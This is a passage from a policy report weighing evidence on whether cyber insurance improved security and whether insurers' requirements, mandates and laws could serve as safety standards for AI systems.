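### Surveys, questionnaires and claims

Surveys suggest that insurers' requirements changed what firms bought. In a survey by the security company Delinea, which Pain and Romanosky cite, about 96% of firms had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, another security company, 76% had increased their security spending to apply for insurance. Both companies benefit when insurance appears to require security products, and neither result shows that the purchases stopped any attacks.

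Insurers' application forms are one reason to doubt that cyber insurance made firms more secure. Romanosky and colleagues found that questions about security policies mostly asked whether a policy existed, not what it contained. Adriko and Nurse, in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, compared application forms with recognised security standards and found that the forms omitted many recommended controls, particularly for responding to incidents. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) still asks whether the applicant encrypts stored data, yes or no, and whether it has written policies for handling sensitive information.

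Insurers didn't always charge less for good answers, either. According to Romanosky's summary of the same research for the privacy association IAPP, the filings contained many flat rates, and only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for security controls. A firm on a flat rate would have paid the same with or without MFA.

Claims are better evidence about which controls work. Allianz Commercial reports that in more than 80% of its claims above €1 million, the customer's decisions contributed significantly to the size of the loss, and that firms could easily have avoided or contained most of these incidents. But an insurer that looks only at claims doesn't see the firms that made the same decisions and had no loss. If 60% of breached firms lacked multi-factor authentication, but so did 60% of other firms, that would be little evidence that it prevents breaches.

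*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, a 2023 analysis by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' questionnaire answers with whether they later had claims. Firms that systematically hardened their computers, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Firms that used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. If 10% of firms without such broad MFA had an incident each year, about 7% of those with it would.

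This is a modest effect for the control that insurers made famous, though it may be understated if some clients exaggerated their use of it. The sixfold difference for hardening may be too large, because firms that configure their computers carefully tend to be careful in other ways. The analysis also compares insured firms only with one another, so it can show that controls matter but not that insurers were the reason firms had them.

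### Insured firms in Germany

Allianz Commercial says that the "loss impact" of German firms with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, while the impact of cybercrime on the whole German economy rose by 250%. Trout and colleagues, who describe the source as a survey of German businesses, cite this as evidence that insurers' requirements and advice work.

Allianz Commercial took the 70% from "insurance industry figures", not from a survey of insured and uninsured firms, and its only footnote for the comparison is to a 2024 presentation by Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Bitkom surveys companies about theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, and estimates the damage to the whole economy. In the next edition, Bitkom (2025) surveyed 1,002 companies and put the damage at €289 billion. Insurers would usually count what a policy covers, such as lost income and the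 cost of restoring computers, and leave out much of what a stolen trade secret is worth to a competitor. So the two figures could grow at different rates even if insured firms were no more secure than others.

Allianz Commercial doesn't say whether "loss impact" means the total for all insured firms or the average per firm. If it is a total, the comparison could understate how well insured firms did. For example, if the number of policyholders rose by 40%, a 70% increase in total losses would be an increase of about 21% per firm.

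Insured firms might have done better than the rest of the economy even without help from insurers, because of the kind of firm that buys cover. ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*, a survey of around 1,200 German companies, found that almost half had cyber insurance and that larger companies were more likely to have it. Large companies have also improved their defences most, and Allianz Commercial reports that criminals are moving to smaller ones. Tresa Stephens, who leads Allianz Commercial's North American cyber business, says companies that buy cover tend to be aware of the risk and more willing to invest in security.

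*German SMEs face lower cyber losses, but risks stay high* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a newer survey by the insurer HDI of about 1,100 people at small and medium-sized German businesses. The survey found that average losses from successful attacks had fallen. This doesn't contradict Bitkom, which measured total damage, because total damage can rise while the average loss per attack falls.

Even if insurance did make German policyholders safer, some of the attacks they avoided may have hit other firms instead. Michael Daum of Allianz says that criminals look for companies that have large revenues and are easy to penetrate, and "are moving down the chain" as these become harder to find. The firms that help Allianz's customers after attacks now work mostly with uninsured and smaller companies.

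### The gap between the best and worst insurers

Trout and colleagues also base an argument on the loss ratios that US insurers report to regulators. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups, they compare the five with the lowest loss ratios to the five with the highest. The lowest five averaged 29%. The gap between the two sets was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, so careful selection, required controls and advice must also be having an effect.

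Selection differs from the other two because it needn't make anyone more secure. Each of the four insurers in the table either did something different or was lucky. Otherwise, all four would have collected $100 million in premiums and paid $60 million in claims, a loss ratio of 60%.

| What changed | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Are customers more secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer charged 50% more | $150 million | $60 million | 40% | No |
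| It replaced risky customers with safer ones | $100 million | $40 million | 40% | No |
| It had a lucky year | $100 million | $40 million | 40% | No |
| Its warnings prevented a third of losses | $100 million | $40 million | 40% | Yes |

Price can have a very large effect on loss ratios. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk* (2020) gives a 2017 loss ratio of 26.1% for US standalone cyber policies, against 66.6% for all property and casualty insurance. This gap probably doesn't mean that cyber insurers were better at preventing losses, since some were guessing their prices at the time. Loss ratios also depend on which firms insurers choose to cover. Trout and colleagues cite a Gallagher Re estimate that better selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%.

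Luck is easy to underestimate here because the insurers are ranked by the same figure the comparison is meant to explain. Suppose all 20 insurers had identical customers, prices and services, and each collected $100 million in premiums and expected ten claims of $5 million. Chance alone would typically put the best five about 38 points ahead of the worst five. If each insurer instead expected 100 claims of $500,000, the gap would be about 12 points. Real insurers have a mix of large and small claims, so chance probably explains some, but not all, of the 53-point gap.

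The wider gap in 2020 is weaker evidence than it looks. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40% while premiums stayed the same, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74, even with no improvement by the best insurers relative to the worst. Trout and colleagues also report that the gap narrowed again once insurers raised their prices, which price changes explain at least as well as prevention does. In earlier solo work, Trout was more cautious about this kind of data and accepted that sound loss ratios for the whole market are little evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers.

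Knowing whether the same five insurers came top every year would help rule out luck, but an insurer could also stay at the top because it had safer customers or charged higher prices. An insurer could run a better test by introducing a new warning service to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing the two halves a year later. Insurers have the customers and the claims data to do this, and it would cost them very little.

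### Where cyber insurers failed

The first problem is that firms give wrong answers on application forms. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it protected its important accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), but Travelers said the company used MFA only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. Travelers avoided the claim, but its MFA requirement had not prevented the attack.

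Scans can catch some wrong answers, for example by finding a remote login page with an old flaw, but they can't show whether a firm has tested its backups or trained its staff. Pain and Romanosky say that most insurers still struggle to assess risk because they see so little of what happens inside their customers' networks. Some customers avoid even free prevention services because they worry that what insurers learn will affect their price or cover.

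Competition can also weaken security requirements. Trout and colleagues argue that when prices are falling, underwriters find it harder to insist on good security because customers can go to a less demanding insurer. US cyber insurance prices have been falling for several years, so this should be happening now, but the results are mixed. In the first half of 2025, the number of Allianz Commercial's claims above €1 million fell by about 30% and the severity of its claims fell by more than half, though these figures cover only six months at one insurer. Claims against US-based insurers rose over the whole year.

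Lawyers create a less obvious problem by limiting what investigators write down after a breach. In the US, a law firm usually runs the hotline that a breached company calls, partly because legal privilege can keep communications with a lawyer out of a later lawsuit. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all, because a customer who sues might obtain the report.

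That protects the company in court, but its own engineers may never learn how to prevent the next attack, and the insurer may not learn which control failed. Insurers helped create this arrangement by choosing many of these lawyers for their panels, and they could change it. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A policyholder would reasonably want some legal protection for that report first, because the report could otherwise increase the damages it has to pay.

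Finally, insurance can make crime more profitable. Suppose a gang demands $500,000, and restoring the computers without paying would cost $2 million in lost income. Paying saves the insurer $1.5 million (if the gang keeps its word), but it also finances attacks on other firms. Most of those firms are insured elsewhere or uninsured, so the insurer that pays the ransom bears little of the cost of those attacks. Of the 67 policies that Romanosky and colleagues examined for cover and exclusions, almost half excluded extortion or ransom and about a third covered it.

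Nobody seems to have measured how many extra attacks this causes. Good backups reduce the need to pay a ransom, which is one reason insurers ask about them. Allianz Commercial reports that criminals now encrypt data in a smaller share of attacks than at any time in six years. But they increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it, which backups can't prevent. Data theft featured in 40% of Allianz Commercial's large claims by value in the first half of 2025, up from 25% in 2024.

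### What an AI insurer could copy

Minimum requirements are the easiest part of cyber insurance to copy. MFA worked as a condition of cover because it was cheap enough for most firms, easy to describe and useful against a common kind of attack. For AI agents, the closest candidate may be a strict limit on what an agent can reach and do, which Trout and colleagues want underwriters to treat much as they treated MFA. The retailer's refund agent, for example, would be able to read orders and pay small refunds but not change prices or delete accounts. An insurer should ask for proof of those settings instead of a yes-or-no answer, and ideally set the requirement before its first year of heavy losses.

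An AI insurer could also copy the hotline and the panel of experts, but a lawyer can't stop a chatbot that is still promising refunds. Trout and colleagues recommend adding engineers who can isolate the system or return it to an earlier version.

Outside scans would be harder to use for AI errors, because a scanner can't detect a wrong refund rule unless someone has given it the right one. An insurer could still regularly test a customer's public chatbot, with the customer's permission and an agreed list of answers. That wouldn't work for an agent that processes invoices inside the company, so the insurer would need access to its logs.

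No single control is likely to help against generative AI errors as widely as multi-factor authentication (MFA) helps against cyberattacks. Limiting a coding agent's permissions can keep it from deleting a database, for example, but does little for a law firm whose research tool invents cases, where someone has to check the citations.

AI insurers have two advantages over cyber insurers. Paying a claim for a chatbot's mistake about a refund rule doesn't fund more mistakes, the way a ransom payment can fund more attacks. And when one airline corrects its chatbot, the error doesn't move to an airline with weaker controls, as a ransomware gang might. Each error that an AI insurer prevents should therefore reduce total harm, except where the cause is an attack such as a prompt injection.

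## Could insurance requirements work as safety standards?

An insurer that refuses to cover a chatbot until someone has tested it is doing part of a regulator's job. Legal scholars call this "regulation by insurance". They use the phrase for the strong claim that insured firms cause less harm than they would if they faced liability alone, even though insurance can make them less careful (moral hazard). Good advice from insurers doesn't prove this claim, because a firm could take the advice and still cause more harm overall now that someone else pays for its mistakes.

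The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a leading case in 2012 that insurers can act as safety regulators. As Trout summarises it, insurers have to estimate harm, decide which precautions are worthwhile and investigate accidents, much as regulators and courts do. They can refuse a careless applicant, make a precaution a condition of cover, or inspect the premises. Each accident an insurer prevents also saves it money until the policy comes up for renewal, and lower losses let it cut prices and win customers.

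Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often capture too little of the benefit of making customers safer. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million finding out which safeguards prevent chatbot errors, and this cuts expected claims by $1,000 a year at each of its 1,000 customers. Saving $1 million a year, it would break even after three years. But at the first renewal, a rival that spent nothing on research can offer these safer customers $1,000 off. The insurer must match that price or lose them, so it recovers only about a third of the $3 million. Abraham and Schwarcz also collected cases in which insurers underpriced cover to gain market share, or helped customers avoid liability without making anyone safer.

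Both sides have evidence. Trout cites research that found strong signs of moral hazard when more drivers bought car insurance. He also cites a study of US drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, but they became 30% safer when monitored, so selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

### When cover could make firms more careful

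In a December 2025 article, Trout tries to say when each side is right. He works for AIUC, though he says the company didn't fund the research. He argues that insurance can improve on liability only if something already makes firms too careless, and that it will do so only if the insurer can observe and change what they do.

A firm may take too little care because it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. A safeguard that costs $400,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $500,000 of expected harm a year. But the firm can lose only its $10 million, so the safeguard would save it just $50,000 a year, and it doesn't buy it. If the firm had to carry $100 million of insurance at a price that matched its risk, the safeguard would cut its annual premium from $1 million to $500,000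 and be worth buying. No such firm would choose to buy the insurance, so economists who make this argument usually pair it with a legal requirement to insure.

Competition can also make firms careless. A company competing for customers will prefer research that improves its product to research that prevents a disaster, especially if rivals can copy the safety work for free. People also tend to neglect rare disasters. Young companies have never seen one, and managers may expect to have left before one happens. An insurer doesn't care which of the companies it insures beats the others, and solvency rules force it to consider very bad years.

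Whether the insurer then does anything useful depends on the policy and the market. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, because inspections cost too much to be worthwhile for small policies. Specialist insurers and mutuals tend to do better. So do insurers with few competitors, since less of their research leaks to rivals. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be effective.

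### Routine errors and catastrophes

These conditions point in different directions for a shop's chatbot and for the company that trained the model behind it.

The retailer described earlier has an AI agent that makes 4,000 harmful errors a year, two of which become claims of $5,000 each. If the average harmful error costs a customer $50, customers lose $200,000 a year and the insurer pays $10,000. A filter that costs $30,000 a year and halves the errors would save customers $100,000 but save the insurer only $5,000 in claims. Even if the insurer halved a $40,000 premium in return, the retailer would still be $10,000 worse off with the filter. Neither the insurer nor the retailer therefore has a reason to want it.

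The insurer never pays for most of the harm in this example, because customers don't notice the error or don't think $50 is worth a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on an official report, argues more generally that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless liability does so first. Liability often doesn't make companies pay for small consumer losses.

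Another reason Trout expects little regulatory benefit here is that the market already penalizes this kind of error. A model provider that solved hallucination would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so providers have a strong incentive to try. The incentive is weaker for deployers, since few people choose a retailer by its chatbot's accuracy. Trout sees more use for insurance in sales between businesses, where buyers can't easily judge a vendor's AI and an insurer's financial backing is a believable signal of quality.

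Model providers could cause much larger losses, and Trout changed his mind about why they would be careless. His 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treated inability to pay as the main reason. In his 2025 article, he compares developers' resources with $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $20 billion judgment wouldn't bankrupt them, though it could have bankrupted many AI start-ups at the time.

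He now puts more weight on the race for market share. He doesn't think the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is a problem for his own proposal, because if the prospect of losing $20 billion wouldn't change how these companies behave, a premium of a few hundred million probably wouldn't either. The case for insuring them therefore rests mostly on what the insurer could make them do as a condition of cover, and much less on the price.

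Insurance requirements could therefore help most with catastrophic risks at model providers, where little cover exists, and least with the routine errors that today's AI policies mostly insure.

### Three precedents

Supporters of regulation by insurance cite many historical successes. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC founders Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, goes back to Benjamin Franklin and fire insurance in Philadelphia. Three later examples are more useful because they involve new technology or professional mistakes.

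| Precedent | What insurers did | What improved | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical testing, from 1894 | Founded a laboratory to test products | Tested equipment became normal | Wiring codes, materials, city inspections |
| Anaesthesia, from the 1980s | Opened old claims files to researchers | Deaths fell by somewhere between 60% and 98% | Oxygen monitors, drugs, training |
| US nuclear plants, after 1979 | Inspected plants and tied cover to a safety body | Serious incidents fell by more than 90% | Federal regulation, reform across the industry |

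Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories because electricity was starting fires in buildings they covered. Manufacturers submitted products for testing, and insurers and building inspectors looked for the laboratory's mark. The laboratory lasted, though it is hard to say how many fires it prevented, because electricity use was growing quickly and cities were adopting wiring codes at the same time. It didn't sell insurance, so failing a product couldn't lose it a policy, whereas AIUC both tests products and insures them. A chatbot can also change the week after its test, while a lamp leaves the factory with the same wiring it had in the laboratory.

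The anaesthesia figures are better, though they are also open to dispute. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 1 in 5,000 in the early 1980s to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000. A 2002 review by the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse put the later rate at about 1 in 13,000, which would make the fall about 60% rather than the 98% implied by the Institute's figures.

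Trout and colleagues give some of the credit to the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists studied insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. The files showed that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because they weren't getting enough oxygen and staff noticed too late. These findings helped make the case for better monitoring. But insurers mainly contributed the files. A professional society ran the project, engineers had developed the monitors, and hospitals were starting to buy them anyway. Still, this is probably the closest precedent for AI errors, because it concerned ordinary mistakes by people trying to do their jobs, and opening the files cost insurers very little.

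*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) relies most on the example of nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers already covered the Three Mile Island plant's liability when a reactor there partly melted down in 1979, and Trout concedes that this gives sceptics a point. The industry then set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Plant owners must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers".

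The insurers' influence is hard to separate from the regulator's. The safety body relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a company's top executives removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which could revoke the company's licence. Scholars of the industry think the threat of stricter public rules keeps the private system working. An AI mutual without a strong regulator behind it would probably be weaker.

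Trout's other examples have the same difficulty. Workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers clearly liable, and US road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Insurers' engineers helped with both, but so did better machines, better roads and, for workplaces, the laws.

### Requirements that bind without a law

A safety standard can work without a statute if businesses must meet it to trade. Suppose an airline will buy a chatbot only from a vendor with AI insurance, and insurers will cover only vendors whose products pass a test that no law requires. The vendor then has to pass the test to sell to the airline.

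Armilla AI, which sells the insurance, says that this has begun and that Fortune 1000 companies are "writing AI insurance into procurement as a standard condition". It names none of those companies and quotes no clause. Three unnamed vendors told Armilla they needed proof of cover to close a sale, which shows that some buyers require it. But nobody appears to have counted such clauses, and most business contracts are private, so the practice could be common or rare.

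Contracts that ask for insurance by type are much more common. According to Trout, general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for AI developers who want large companies as customers. Such clauses do little for AI safety. If the airline's contract demands $5 million of technology E&O cover, the vendor can satisfy it with a policy that excludes AI, and the insurance certificate will usually show the policy type and limit but not the exclusions. A useful clause would have to name AI errors, set a limit for them and rule out an AI exclusion. Even then, the airline might get only a promise of payment, because unless every insurer demands a test, the vendor can buy from one that doesn't.

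CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the US and says it is "regulating by withdrawal". It argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. That can be true of a construction project whose bank requires insurance, but it seems much less true of chatbots, which businesses adopted in huge numbers without checking their insurance policies.

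Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a more hopeful view of insurers' caution, citing cyber insurance, where nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication normal. But firms that installed multi-factor authentication could get cover. An absolute AI exclusion applies however careful a firm is, so firms don't learn from it what they would have to do to be insured.

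Courts could also turn insurers' requirements into something like law. Trout notes that courts in negligence cases often judge whether a defendant took reasonable care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If insurers made most airlines check their chatbots' answers against the published rules, an airline that didn't check would look careless, whether or not it was insured.

Following common practice doesn't prove that a company took reasonable care, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI vendor that met its insurer's standard could be held liable for the same reason if the standard was poor.

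Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine how an AI system works and treat its built-in safeguards as evidence of whether the people behind it took proper care. If courts adopted this proposal, an insurer's test report could matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

An insurer that covers a whole industry can end up paying more claims if it finds a better safeguard, because once one customer adopts it, the others look negligent by comparison. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring its worst customers up to the usual standard but to be less keen on raising that standard. Strict liability would remove this disincentive, because the insurer would pay for every accident whatever the usual practice was.

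### The argument from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers will do little to make many AI systems safer. They draw on two decades of cyber insurance, in which they think insurers mostly failed to reduce their customers' risk. (Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 article against the general claim, so the two critiques aren't independent.)

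Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers lack data because companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and sometimes even the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. Assessing a system properly takes experts whom few insurers employ, and brokers and customers will press for a short questionnaire instead. Without a good assessment, insurers can't reward careful firms with lower prices. They also can't be sure which safeguards to demand, because there is little agreement about what works. They can, however, hire lawyers and ask for measures that look good in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this to reduce liability while leaving the systems about as dangerous as before. They make an exception for risks such as crashes by driverless cars, which are public and frequent enough for insurers to collect data on them.

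Trout accepts much of this but thinks AI is easier to study than they suggest. Testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, whereas nobody could melt down a nuclear reactor as a test. He also points to the controls and network scans that cyber insurers eventually adopted. Even a crude premium, he argues, will discourage reckless growth if it rises with the scale of a company's AI business.

That last reply works better for model providers than for deployers. If a usage-based premium leads the retailer to send fewer questions to its AI agent, employees will have to answer the rest, which is safer only if they are more accurate than the agent.

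Schwarcz and Wolff's objection seems weakest where an AI system has a narrow task. An insurer can measure how often a refund agent misstates the rules, and checking answers against the rules is an obvious safeguard. The objection seems strongest for catastrophes at model providers, where there are no past losses to learn from and the experts work for the companies being insured. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in covering those risks. He argues that an insurer with billions at stake can't wait for data and will have to build models and demand safeguards. That gives the insurer a motive to look for safeguards, but it may not find ones that work.

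They agree on one remedy, mandatory disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports of AI risks and incidents, and Trout says transparency rules would make it harder for insurers and their customers to hide bad news. Wolff added in Tufts Now in May 2026 that better disclosure could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage.

### Should governments make firms buy cover?

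If firms won't buy the insurance that would make them safer, a government could require it. Trout compares two versions.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
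| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Insurance from a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Not allowed |

He thinks the broad version would achieve very little. Insurers would compete for the new business, spread their attention over thousands of small customers and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives, and insurers would exclude the worst risks from their policies.

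The required coverage could also cost far more than a small retailer could pay. Trout puts typical premiums for technology E&O at 0.3% to 3% of the limit, so a $100 million policy would cost $300,000 to $3 million a year. A sensible law would let small firms buy much less coverage, but insurers would then have even less reason to inspect them.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the broad mandate in it has every other fault too. A mandate could cover many firms and still ban captives, forbid the worst exclusions and scale the coverage limit to the size of the business. Trout's argument shows that a badly designed mandate would fail, but not that breadth alone would make it fail.

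Under the narrow version, one insurer would focus on a few companies. Insurers suggested to Trout that smaller policies would cost 6% to 10% of their limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford, but he expects hardly anyone to offer cover much above $500 million. Requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban on building the product. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they didn't, threaten to make insurers cover them through a compulsory pool.

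The proposed mandate would fall on a handful of model providers, not on the vendors and deployers AIUC sells to, so the proposal isn't obviously self-serving. But it wouldn't help with most of the losses in this report, because a mutual concerned with biological weapons would have little interest in errors such as an airline's chatbot misquoting a refund rule.

### Laws and bills up to December 2026

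Neither the EU nor any US state appears to require businesses to insure against generative AI errors. The European Parliament came closest in 2020, when it asked for a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive without an insurance requirement, then withdrew it.

AI companies generally don't have to carry insurance, but driverless cars are a partial exception. California requires companies that test them to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Because companies can use their own funds, the law can make sure victims get paid without involving an outside insurer who might insist on safer cars.

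California has chosen disclosure for the most advanced models. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which focused more on developers' liability. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that S.B. 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In the latter case, the penalty would be less than 0.1% of the damage, so it adds almost nothing to a developer's incentive to be careful. The limit doesn't apply to what victims can claim in court.

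Other laws and bills protect firms that follow a standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's risk framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't help an airline whose customer sues it for negligence. California's S.B. 813, as introduced in 2025, would have gone further by giving AI developers a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified them. Trout doubts that such a law is needed for ordinary product failures, because insurers and vendors are already starting to provide assurance without one.

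Ohio has offered a similar defence since 2018 to businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard and then suffer a data breach. This gives firms a clear reason to adopt the standard, but victims bear the loss when the standard fails. If certification had protected Air Canada, Moffatt would not have recovered the $650.88 he lost because of its chatbot's wrong answer. An insurance requirement, by contrast, makes money available to compensate victims. Legislators who combined the two would need to decide which aim takes priority.

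### How private standards could fail

A liability insurer saves money when claims fall, whether or not errors fall too. Suppose the retailer adds a line to its website saying that the chatbot may be wrong and that customers should check the official rules. If the line halves successful claims, it saves the insurer as much as the $30,000 filter would and costs nothing, but customers still get 4,000 harmful answers a year. An insurer's checklist could include many measures like this. Trout points to research on insurance for employment claims, where insurers focused more on coaching employers to avoid lawsuits than on fair treatment of staff.

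Clearer and stricter liability would help, because insurers gain less from legal manoeuvres when a claimant doesn't have to prove fault. This is presumably why insurers' engineers did so much safety work after workers' compensation laws made employers liable. But insurers might lobby against such laws, and an insurance mandate would give them more customers whose liability they wanted to limit, as well as premium income to pay for the lobbying.

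Trout offers three reasons not to worry too much: lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, courts tend to award more when they know that a defendant is insured, and a study of the US tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. Only the study is very convincing. Larger awards against insured defendants would give insurers more reason to lobby. Insurers have also lobbied for stricter rules when these suited them, as they did for airbags in cars.

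The remaining danger is that governments do less because insurers seem to be doing the job. Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other, and that insurers sometimes try out standards that later become law. The nuclear industry fits that description, but cyber insurance may not. Schwarcz and Wolff think the US could have made cyber incident reporting compulsory twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that insurers and other private firms would collect the data.
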